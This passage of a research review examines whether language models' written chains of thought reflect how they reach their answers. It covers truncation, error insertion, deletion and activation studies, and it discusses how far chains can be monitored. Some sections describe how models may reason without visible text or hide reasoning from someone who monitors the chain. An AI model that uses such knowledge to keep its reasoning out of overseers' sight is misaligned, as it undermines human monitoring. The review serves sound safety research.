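Two other findings are harder to explain as carelessness. The models wrote longer chains as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse the chains became shorter, even though the models had plenty of room to write more. Giving a model the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi also did not help it solve larger puzzles, although it then only had to carry out the steps.

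A constant rate of small errors can also cause a sudden collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it solves the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 28% with 7 and almost never with 10. The same effect made some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models. It doesn't explain Claude's failure on the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

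The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. It makes three objections:

- The largest solutions were too long to write out, and some models stopped on purpose after describing the pattern.
- With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution, so the test counted models as failing at something impossible.
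- When asked for a program that prints the moves, models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its river-crossing objection is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) reran both puzzles. When the river crossings were solvable, models handled more than 100 pairs. They still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the output does not fully explain the failures.

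*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) went much further by dividing the work. For 20 disks, the team asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time, repeating each request and choosing the answer by vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This shows that a model can apply a rule correctly for more than a million moves if voting corrects its occasional errors. It isn't evidence that the model could have planned the solution, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps.

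### Proofs that a computer can check

Both 2025 papers make it seem unlikely that a model could produce a long, valid argument about something new. Mathematics is a good place to look for one because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Results in early 2026 were modest. *FormalProofBench* (2026) tested models on graduate-level proofs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced an acceptable proof for 33.5% of the problems, and the runner-up did so for 18.5%.

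In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version.

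No one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. Individual steps in Claude's proof may well resemble steps in the training data, as they do in most human proofs, so the proof is consistent with the idea that models build on familiar patterns. But it shows that such patterns can add up to a long and valid argument for something new. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end, so Claude did not do all the planning.

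The proof is weaker evidence of how reliable a model is on its own, because Lean can reject a faulty step so that the model tries again. Without such checks, if each line had a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the rest, all 76,000 lines would be right only about once in 2,000 attempts. Voting caught slips in a similar way in the Tower of Hanoi, but Shojaee's team gave their models no such help.

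The proof also doesn't show whether a model's written steps are faithful. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the steps, and it would accept the same lines whether a person, a model or a random generator wrote them. The long and short versions are both valid, but they can't both record how Claude first reached the result. A finished proof is also a different text from the chain of thought a model writes while looking for one.

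*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked a model's predicted answer as its chain of thought grew, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the very broad Humanity's Last Exam. On average, between 32% and 67% of the chain came after the last change of answer. That text can't have led the model to its answer, though the model might have been checking its work and would have changed the answer if it had found a mistake. *HyperLogic* describes similar-looking chains, in which models recalculate and write out the complete answer several times. On its easiest problems, the two wordiest models typically wrote more than 27,000 tokens, while the others wrote between 5,600 and 12,500.

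## Cutting short, corrupting and isolating the written steps

Researchers have tested whether models rely on their written steps by cutting chains of thought short, adding mistakes to them, deleting single sentences and rerunning individual steps in isolation. Results differ greatly between tasks and models, and an unchanged answer is hard to interpret.

### Four tests on one question

In 2023 Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, published four tests of this kind. In one of their algebra questions, 30% of a population own at least one TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what share of the population has at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and chose the option 7.2%.

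| Test | Change to the steps | What would count against faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Keep only the beginning, such as the sentence about the 30%, and ask for the answer | The model already chooses 7.2% |
| Adding a mistake | Change 24% to 20% and let the model continue from there | The model still chooses 7.2% |
| Paraphrasing | Have a language model reword the beginning, then let the tested model continue | Accuracy falls, although the meaning is the same |
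| Filler | Replace all the steps with rows of dots | Accuracy rises above that of answering without steps |

Early answering and added mistakes test for post-hoc rationalisation. If the model would choose 7.2% before writing the multiplication, it didn't need the multiplication. When the team planted the mistake, the model went on to calculate 20% of 30% as 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. If it had picked the closest option, 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake.

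The paraphrasing and filler tests check whether the written steps help in ways that a reader can't see, and neither found such a benefit. Rewording the steps would destroy any information hidden in the choice of words, but accuracy closely matched the original on almost all tasks. The filler test uses rows of dots, as Wei, Wang and colleagues did, but on more tasks and at more lengths. The dots again didn't raise accuracy, and they slightly lowered it on some tasks.

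Theory predicts this result for dots on some tasks. If an experimenter replaces a chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, accuracy can be no higher than a fixed number of passes through the network could achieve, regardless of how the model was trained (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026). On a task that requires a long series of dependent steps, all the benefit must therefore come from the chain's content.

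### How much the answers changed

The team ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences.

The early-answering test cuts each chain after every sentence and measures how often the answer matches the one given after the full chain. The score is the area above the curve that plots these matches against the share of the chain kept. It is 0 if the answer never changes, and a higher score means the answer relies more on the chain. The test that adds mistakes to the chain uses the same scoring.

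| Task | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without → with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 → 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
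| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

Writing out steps changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks. The scores for added mistakes may be slightly too low. The team judged at least 80% of the added mistakes to be plausible, but some of the rest may not have been mistakes.

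The model relied most on its steps on the two tasks where it did worst without them. Lanham's team suggests that it may have relied on the steps because it couldn't do these tasks otherwise.

### Model size or accuracy

To compare models of different sizes, the team used a simpler measure, how often a model gives the same answer with and without the written steps. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. The team also tested addition problems, whose difficulty they could control. The two answers matched more often in larger models and when there were fewer numbers to add. The team concluded that people who need faithful explanations may have to choose a less capable model.

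High accuracy alone can produce this pattern. On ARC Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model was right 96% of the time both with and without steps. Even if it never got the same question wrong both times, both answers would be right, and therefore identical, on 92% of questions. A model this accurate will show high agreement however it uses its steps.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. On ARC Easy, Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters gave the same answer with and without steps 76%, 84% and 91% of the time. These rates were almost identical to the models' accuracy without steps, which was 76%, 85% and 93%.

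A very weak model can also give the same answer twice. The smallest model in the study, a version of Pythia with 70 million parameters, did so on 99.4% of the ARC Easy questions but was right only about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. Such models tend to pick the same letter whatever the question is. Bentham's team corrected for this by shuffling the answer options and asking again without steps:

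corrected score = (share of answers that are the same with and without steps) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

Suppose the small Pythia model picks the same letter 99% of the time after the options are shuffled. Its corrected score is then 0.994/0.99, or about 1. A model that consistently picks the correct option, wherever it appears, will pick the same letter only about a quarter of the time when there are four options. If Llama 2 70B does this, its corrected score is 0.911/0.25, or about 3.6. A higher score means less faithful reasoning, so the small model looks less faithful than the large one before the correction and more faithful after it.

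Across models and tasks, accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation (R²) in the original measure but 74% in the corrected one. Bentham and colleagues reported 91% in the first version of their paper, where they shuffled the options between the runs with and without steps instead of dividing. They argue that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is too crude to represent faithfulness, since a model's steps don't become less faithful just because it gets more questions right.

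Some of the correlation comes from the correction, which divides by a number that is small for accurate models. But the ARC Easy figures show that high accuracy also raises the uncorrected measure. Larger Llama 2 models still appeared less faithful, with or without the correction. In slides about the paper, Bentham and colleagues ask whether larger models are really less faithful, or whether current methods can't find evidence that their steps are faithful.

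Other measures don't necessarily have this problem. Liu and colleagues' measure, explained in the first section, has no consistent link with correctness but is clearly linked to uncertainty. When a model spread its probability over several answers, its final answer also drew more information from parts of the chain it shouldn't have needed. However, Liu and colleagues compared individual chains, while Bentham's team compared whole models.

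### Running one step on its own

Cassandra Cohen and William Cohen tested individual steps on BBH in *Watch Your Steps*. They rewrote the worked examples for all 23 tasks as logs of a program's run, where each step is a function call with stated inputs and an output. The prompt describes the functions but does not include their code, and the model imitates the log without an interpreter running anything.

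For a question about whether the soccer player Santi Cazorla could plausibly have scored a touchdown, the log has three main steps:

1. "sport_for" takes "Santi Cazorla" and returns "soccer".
2. "sport_for" takes "scored a touchdown" and returns "NFL football and rugby".
3. "consistent_sports" takes both results and returns False.

The format had little effect on accuracy. One of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models averaged 86.4% with logs and 85.5% with ordinary steps. On Boolean expressions, it scored 95.3% with logs and 92.6% with ordinary steps.

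The logs show where a chain went wrong. If a step returns "rugby" as Cazorla's sport, that is a *local error*, because the step's output is wrong. In a *non-local error*, every step gives a correct output for its inputs, but the steps don't fit together, so checking each call separately would not reveal the error. For example, the model might correctly return "soccer" but then pass "rugby" to the comparison, which correctly finds that rugby is consistent with a touchdown.

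The two researchers read all the wrong answers in a sample of 30 questions per task and found non-local errors in 22% of them. More than 80% of these errors came from three tasks: closing brackets, identifying shapes, and judging whether arguments are valid. Non-local errors were more common in tasks where the sequence of calls varied a lot between questions (a correlation of 0.51), but were almost uncorrelated with the number of steps (0.04). The researchers conclude that the model had guessed the wrong procedure from the worked examples. They found no such errors on Boolean expressions, even though the sequence of calls varied a lot in that task.

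They then tested whether each step depends only on its stated inputs, a property they call *modularity*. If step i uses function f with input x, its output y is modular when

P(y | f, x) = P(y | f, x and everything earlier in the log)

To test whether a step was modular, the researchers ran it by itself in a new prompt, put its output back into the log and had the model write the rest. If it was, the completed logs should look the same on average as before.

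A small experiment shows why accuracy alone can't settle whether the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. The researchers removed the first input from the "consistent_sports" step, leaving it with only one sport to compare. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 98.4% compared with 97.4%, because the model could still read the missing sport elsewhere in the log. When they ran the broken step by itself, its output matched the original only 57% of the time, as expected. But when they put this output back into the log, accuracy was still 97.4%. The model often added another comparison and got it right, which raised the average number of steps from 4.30 to 4.65.

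In the main tests, the researchers therefore also compared the number of steps and the order of the calls. They found that the step that resolves a "not" in Boolean expressions wasn't modular, because replacing its output changed the later calls, though not the share of correct answers. Among 25 steps from the 12 language tasks, only three showed a significant change, and restarting the model halfway through the log may explain one of those. Most language steps seem to use little beyond their stated inputs, although failing to find a change doesn't prove that a step is modular.

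The "not" step was also often wrong. Its output was correct in 23 of the 30 cases checked (77%), even though the model got about 95% of Boolean questions right on a separate test set. The step's mistakes may often have cancelled out or had no effect on the value of the whole expression, or the model may have worked out the answer without relying on that step.

### Deleting sentences from newer models' chains

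Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied a version of early answering to reasoning models, tracking the probability of the final answer after each step. They found that this probability often jumps to a high, stable value in a single step, well before the chain ends. Stopping the model at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The later steps were therefore mostly unnecessary, but the earlier ones may still have produced the answer.

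*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests 16 models on up to six tasks by deleting one sentence at a time from the written steps. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of sentences that lead to the same answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. The table gives both percentages for judging whether film reviews are positive and for solving GSM8K word problems.

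| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

The paper calls steps *decorative* if deleting them rarely changes the answer and writing them does little for accuracy. It calls Kimi's steps on GSM8K *scaffolding* because writing them raises accuracy by 94 points even though no single sentence seems to matter. Only models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, regularly had high necessity, and the paper concludes that this training makes steps faithful.

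"Decorative" seems fair for film reviews, because the review is still in the prompt and GPT-5.4 can classify "very, very slow" as a complaint without five sentences of analysis. In mathematics, low necessity may just mean that the chain repeats itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also found that changing one step had little effect, and attributed this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps.

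Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain necessity as low as 0.1%, because that would take at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. But their inequality gives 1,000 as the maximum, not the minimum. Two would be enough, because if each leads to the answer on its own, deleting a sentence from one changes nothing and necessity is zero.

Some of the high scores are also suspicious. A review is either positive or negative, so o4-mini should match its original answer about half the time even by guessing. Given the review and one sentence, it matched only 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the marking program couldn't read most of its replies and counted them as changed answers. Kimi's accuracy on reviews without steps was 3%, and 0% with stricter formatting instructions. Scores that far below chance suggest unreadable answers more than an inability to do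 the task without steps, though the paper takes the 0% as proof of that inability.

In the paper's own example, a news classification task, Claude Opus first appeared to have a necessity of 73% and an accuracy of 27%. After the authors fixed the program that extracted its answers, necessity was 3.5% and accuracy was 86%. The claim that reinforcement learning makes steps faithful should therefore be retested with unreadable replies counted separately.

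### The sentence that states the answer

The last sentence of a chain usually states the answer, so Lanham's team paraphrased only the beginnings of chains to avoid giving the answer away. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) measured how much that last sentence matters, using written solutions from GSM8K.

When Garcia planted errors in the last third of each solution, the accuracy of Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 points. After he removed the sentence "The answer is…", the same kind of errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points. This suggests that the first drop came mostly from the model copying the stated answer, rather than from errors in the final calculations.

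Garcia then varied the reasoning and the final sentence independently. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was:

| | Correct answer stated | Wrong answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

This model relied on the text, but much more on the stated answer than on the reasoning. In other tests with correct reasoning and a wrong final sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so only 1% of the time. Larger models may be better at noticing the contradiction, or may solve the problem again from the question. The solutions came from the benchmark, so the tests measured how models read a finished chain, not how they use one while writing it.

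### Ignored or repaired

Letting a model continue after a planted error gives it a chance to recover. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) did this on a large scale with Google's Gemma 2 9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest. The model ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. Its original accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BBH, and Jia and Mu conclude that models rely on their steps more when a task is hard for them.

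The type of error also made a big difference. On BBH's multistep arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, but misleading text did so only 18.6% of the time. On Boolean expressions, the rate for changed numbers was 18.9%, but this is weak evidence of how much the model relies on its written steps, because the numbers have nothing to do with the logic.

The BBH figure is probably too high as well. Human annotators checked a random sample and found that the marking program had misread some correct answers, especially those that were words or option letters. They judged that 24% of errors on BBH carried through to the answer, compared with the program's 44%. This was still higher than on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

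When the answer stayed correct, Jia and Mu tried to distinguish between a model that ignored the error and one that corrected it. They had a language model classify each continuation, and the share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions. The 89% came from the instructions that required an explicit correction, which agreed best with the human annotators. Most recoveries therefore happened without comment, but some of these may still have been corrections, since a model can replace a wrong number with the right one without mentioning the error.

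A model that ignores the altered step may still rely on its other steps. After the error, Gemma could write several correct steps and base its answer on those, so the 94.5% of GSM8K cases that the paper classifies as ignoring the error don't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer. In the sports logs, for example, the model got around an incorrect step by writing an extra, correct comparison. Testing whether the new steps mattered would require stopping the model from writing them.

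*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) alters a step, deletes the later ones and measures the effect on the answer directly. According to Basu and Chakraborty's summary, steps stopped affecting the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. Deleting the later steps prevents the model from correcting the altered step in writing, but it can still go back to the question and work out the answer internally.

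The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. In Jia and Mu's experiment, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong final answer on BBH in 16.8% of cases, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Basu and Chakraborty's deletion test, by contrast, suggested that models distilled from R1 depend heavily on their steps. Both results could be right if these models need their steps but have learned to check them. A model that corrects its mistakes would then look less faithful in an error test than one that follows them.

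Passing a test of reliance is also weak evidence that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that many chains that omit an influential hint pass other tests of faithfulness. In some models, more than half of these chains do.

A changed answer can be ambiguous too. Many of these experiments count any wrong answer as a sign that the model followed the error, although the altered text may have caused a different mistake. The evidence is stronger if the error implies one particular wrong answer and the model gives that answer. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) uses a task where every altered step implies a particular wrong answer, and finds that larger models follow their steps more, the opposite of the trend Lanham's team reported.

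## Changing one step while a model tracks swapped objects

BBH's object-tracking questions describe pairs of people swapping objects, such as coloured balls, and ask who ends up with what. On the three-object version, the largest Flan-PaLM did no better than guessing without written steps, and writing them roughly doubled its accuracy. Esther Xin, an independent researcher, designed a stricter version of this task for *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (October 2026). A short program can work out the correct state after every swap, so an experimenter who alters a step knows which wrong answer a model that relies on it should give.

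### Four letters in four boxes

Each problem puts the letters A, B, C and D in four numbered boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. After each swap, the model writes down what is in every box. If the boxes start as A B C D, swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and swapping boxes 2 and 3 then gives B C A D.

Suppose the experimenter changes the first written state to C A B D and lets the model continue. A model that relies on the written state swaps boxes 2 and 3 and ends at C B A D, while a model that ignores the written state still ends at B C A D.

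The original and edited steps always lead to different final arrangements. Repeating a swap undoes it, so the same series of swaps can't turn two different arrangements into the same one. In a Boolean expression, by contrast, a planted error can leave the result unchanged when "True or" comes before it. There are also 24 possible arrangements, so a model that guesses will match the one implied by the edit only about 4% of the time.

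The prompt contained three worked examples in which every step restated the swap and listed all four boxes. In a pilot with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost every step wrong. Xin added the labels and restated the swaps so that the task would test tracking rather than formatting. She generated 1,800 problems, 300 at each of six lengths, and gave each model every problem in four forms, for a total of 7,200 items per model. The paper analyses three of the forms: with steps, with the answer only, and with an edited step.

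Xin tested 25 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. These include a compressed copy of one model and eight snapshots of OLMo 2 from different points in its training.

### How often the answer followed the edit

A run counts as following the edit only if both the later steps and the answer match what the edit implies. The table gives the percentages for models with training beyond text prediction. The second column shows the share of problems on which the model's unedited chain was correct up to the step the experimenter would edit.

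| Model | Correct up to the edit | Followed the edit | Followed, if correct up to the edit | Answer only, 2 swaps | Answer only, 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 43.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 86.1 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.2 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 46.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6 | 26.7 | 48.7 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
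| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 20.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

The base versions of Qwen3, which were trained only to predict text, gave similar results. They followed the edit 15.9% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97.3% at 14 billion. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of model size fits the ten Qwen3 models fairly well (R² = 0.89), and the rate reaches half its maximum at about 1 billion parameters.

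Models that didn't follow the edit rarely returned to the correct states, and none did so in more than 6% of runs. The smallest Qwen3 in the table reached some other wrong state in 55% of runs and gave no readable answer in 24%. It had usually lost track of the letters, so its low score doesn't mean that it knew the answer independently of its steps.

Qwen3's base models with 4 billion or more parameters followed the edit at least 93% of the time without any reinforcement learning, which is also relevant to Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that only such training makes models depend on their steps. Xin switched off the long reasoning mode of the other Qwen3 models, so her results don't show how reasoning models use their much longer chains.

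### Separating reliance from skill

Across the 25 models, the share of problems a model tracked correctly up to the edit correlated at 0.99 with the share in which it followed the edit. This looks like the problem Bentham's team found in earlier tests, where a supposed measure of faithfulness mostly reflected accuracy. A model that often swaps the wrong boxes can't carry an edit forward correctly, so it would score low even if it depended completely on the text.

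Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only the problems on which a model's own chain had been correct up to the edited step. The rate for the smallest Qwen3 rose from 17.8% to 43.5%, so much of its low score came from poor tracking. Among the 12 models that tracked at least half the problems correctly up to that step, the rate still rose with model size (rank correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that larger models rely on their steps more even when correctness is held fixed.

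But the control accounts for correctness only up to the edit, and the model still has to carry out the remaining swaps. If it relies entirely on the written states and gets each swap right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow an edit through eight more swaps only 66% of the time. With 99% accuracy per swap, it will do so 92% of the time. Errors in the remaining swaps were common. Gemma 3 4B was correct up to the edited step on 93.7% of problems, but it got only 30.0% of the 24-swap problems right.

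Some of the remaining trend therefore probably also reflects skill. A better comparison would start the same model from the same point with the correct state, and measure how often it completes the rest without a mistake. If it followed edits as often as it completed the correct version, there would be no sign that it relied on anything except the text. This affects the results for the largest models much less, because those models made almost no mistakes.

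### Following the text and needing it

A model might follow an altered step simply because it continues whatever text it is given. In the edited items, the prompt contains the beginning of a solution, and the model must continue it in a prescribed format that has no place to note that the last step looks wrong.

The scores without steps count against part of this objection. On problems with four or more swaps, the 12 models that tracked well averaged 4.1% when they gave only the answer, close to the 4.2% expected from random guessing. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.2%, probably because many of its replies were unreadable, but leaving it out raises the average only to about 4.5%.

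Even this overstates what the models could do. Every test problem has an even number of swaps, so only 12 of the 24 arrangements can be reached from a given start. A model that knew this and guessed among the 12 would be right 8.3% of the time. With written steps, Qwen3 14B got nearly every problem right at every length, so writing the steps must have let it solve problems that it couldn't solve without them.

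This result supports a more general argument, which Xin takes from Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), that a model that can't do a task without a chain of thought has trouble hiding its reasoning from someone who monitors the chain. If a task needs more consecutive steps than the model can manage in one pass, the model has to write out some intermediate results, where a reader can see them. On this view, whether a model relies on its steps depends on how hard the task is for that model. Lanham's team found that larger models often depended less on their steps, and Xin's explanation is that those models could answer many of the questions without them.

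The argument has a gap, because the text a model needs to write doesn't necessarily have to be readable. Xin notes that Pfau and colleagues (2024) found models can do some computation over meaningless filler tokens. In the box task, though, changing the content of one step changed the answer, so the content did matter there.

A model can also follow steps it doesn't need. Qwen3 14B solved 175 of the 300 two-swap problems without writing any steps. Yet it failed to follow the edit on only about 7 of all 1,800 problems. Even if all of these were two-swap problems, it followed the edit on more than 97% of the two-swap problems, including most of the ones it could solve without steps.

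Similarly, a model could recover from an edit in a longer problem without silently redoing every swap from the start, which Xin argues is the only way. The steps before the edited one are still correct, so the model could go back to the last correct state and apply two swaps to it. Qwen3 14B can apply two swaps without writing steps more than half the time, at least in a two-swap problem, but it almost never did so here.

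When a model follows an edit, this therefore shows that it relies on the step, but not that it needs it. The evidence that models need the steps comes from their scores without them, and only on problems with four or more swaps. Xin also points out that a model may be doing some of the computation internally while it follows the text.

Larger models may treat errors differently when they have more freedom. According to Xin's summary, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) added errors to mathematical chains and found that larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones. A wrong number there usually contradicts something in the question, so a capable model can notice it and recalculate. But an altered arrangement of letters looks like any other arrangement, so a model can notice the change only by checking it against the previous step.

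### When models need fewer steps

The models failed at four swaps because of what they had learned, and better models could succeed. As with short Boolean expressions, a network can work on several parts at once. It can combine the first swap with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the results. This takes two rounds for four swaps and five rounds for 24, and a large model has enough layers for that. The theoretical limits on serial computation don't rule this out for four letters, however long the list of swaps.

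A model that can carry out more swaps in a single pass needs fewer written steps for the same problem. On a 24-swap problem, a model that manages one swap at a time needs all 24 written states. One that manages two needs 12, one that manages four needs 6, and one that manages all 24 needs none. The Qwen3 models showed early signs of this ability as their size increased, with answer-only accuracy on two swaps rising from 8.7% to 58.3%.

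There is evidence that newer models are getting better at reasoning without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability improves as *perplexity* falls in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and with some changes to the network's architecture.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it,

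log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that this kind of prediction is the source of most of a modern model's intelligence, and that the other methods developers use mainly put it to use.

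Getting better at predicting text could plausibly improve a model's unwritten reasoning, because much human text gives results without the working. If a document lists some swaps and then states the final arrangement, a model can predict that arrangement reliably only by working it out before the first letter appears, so training rewards the model for doing this.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. The figures come from one company's code, so they don't show how quickly models are improving at any particular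 kind of unwritten reasoning.

Architecture may also affect how much a model needs to write out. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times. This would allow more consecutive computation before each token and so reduce the need for written steps. Safety researchers had already said that Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

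These findings are compatible with Xin's. As models get larger, they may follow their steps more closely on tasks they can't do without them, while the number of such tasks shrinks. Xin's largest model had 14 billion parameters and tracked letters in a fixed format, so her experiment can't show which tasks a model like Astra needs steps for. She recommends monitoring accuracy without steps as models improve.

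The OpenAI team treats a model's ability to reason without written steps as an imperfect proxy for how hard the model is to monitor. The proxy is imperfect partly because a model may keep using steps it no longer needs, as Qwen3 14B did on problems with two swaps. But once a model can answer without steps, its success on a task is no longer evidence that it used them, so experimenters have to test directly whether it does.

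How much a model must write to do a task also depends on which model a developer chooses. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model set to reason for longer can match a larger one set to reason briefly. For some tasks, a developer could therefore use a model that still has to write out most of its work.

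## What happens inside a model as it solves a Boolean expression

The experiments so far changed a model's text and observed the effect on its answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) did this in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* for Boolean expressions much longer than BBH's, and concluded that the model actively computes as it writes. Another team found that, on different tasks, a model's answer can be predicted from its activations before it writes the first step.

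### Trees with 31 operations

Each expression in Chun's main experiment starts with 32 values, each True or False. Operations combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. That takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 operations. The expression can be drawn as a tree in which each operation is a *node*. A node's *children* are the two operations whose results it uses, and its *parent* is the operation that uses its result. Besides "and" and "or", the expressions contain "xor", which gives True if exactly one of two inputs is True. For example, "(True and False) or (True xor True)" becomes "False or False", which is False.

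The team generated 256 of these expressions, half of them True, and numbered the nodes from the bottom up. The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight model from Mistral. The team prompted it to solve the nodes in order and to write a heading, a "Logic" line and a "Result" line for each. If a node combines nodes 1 and 2, its Logic line might be "[01] and [02] -> True and True", followed by the result, "True".

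With these steps, Ministral got 254 of the 256 final answers right (99.2%). When prompted to answer immediately, it got 59% right. Assuming it guessed at random when it couldn't solve an expression, it solved only about 18% of them without steps. Accuracy without steps fell as the trees grew taller, while accuracy with steps stayed above 98%. Theory predicts this benefit for long expressions, but BBH's short ones were too easy to show it.

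As with the swaps, though, a network could do many operations in parallel, and five rounds would be enough here. Ministral has more than 30 layers, so it probably failed without written steps because it had never learned to work in parallel this way.

In 251 cases (98.0%), all 31 results were right. The other three solutions with correct answers had a mistake in an intermediate result, presumably one that a later "and" or "or" kept from affecting the answer. So the written steps were nearly always a valid solution, whether or not the network relied on them.

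### Activations, probes and capacity

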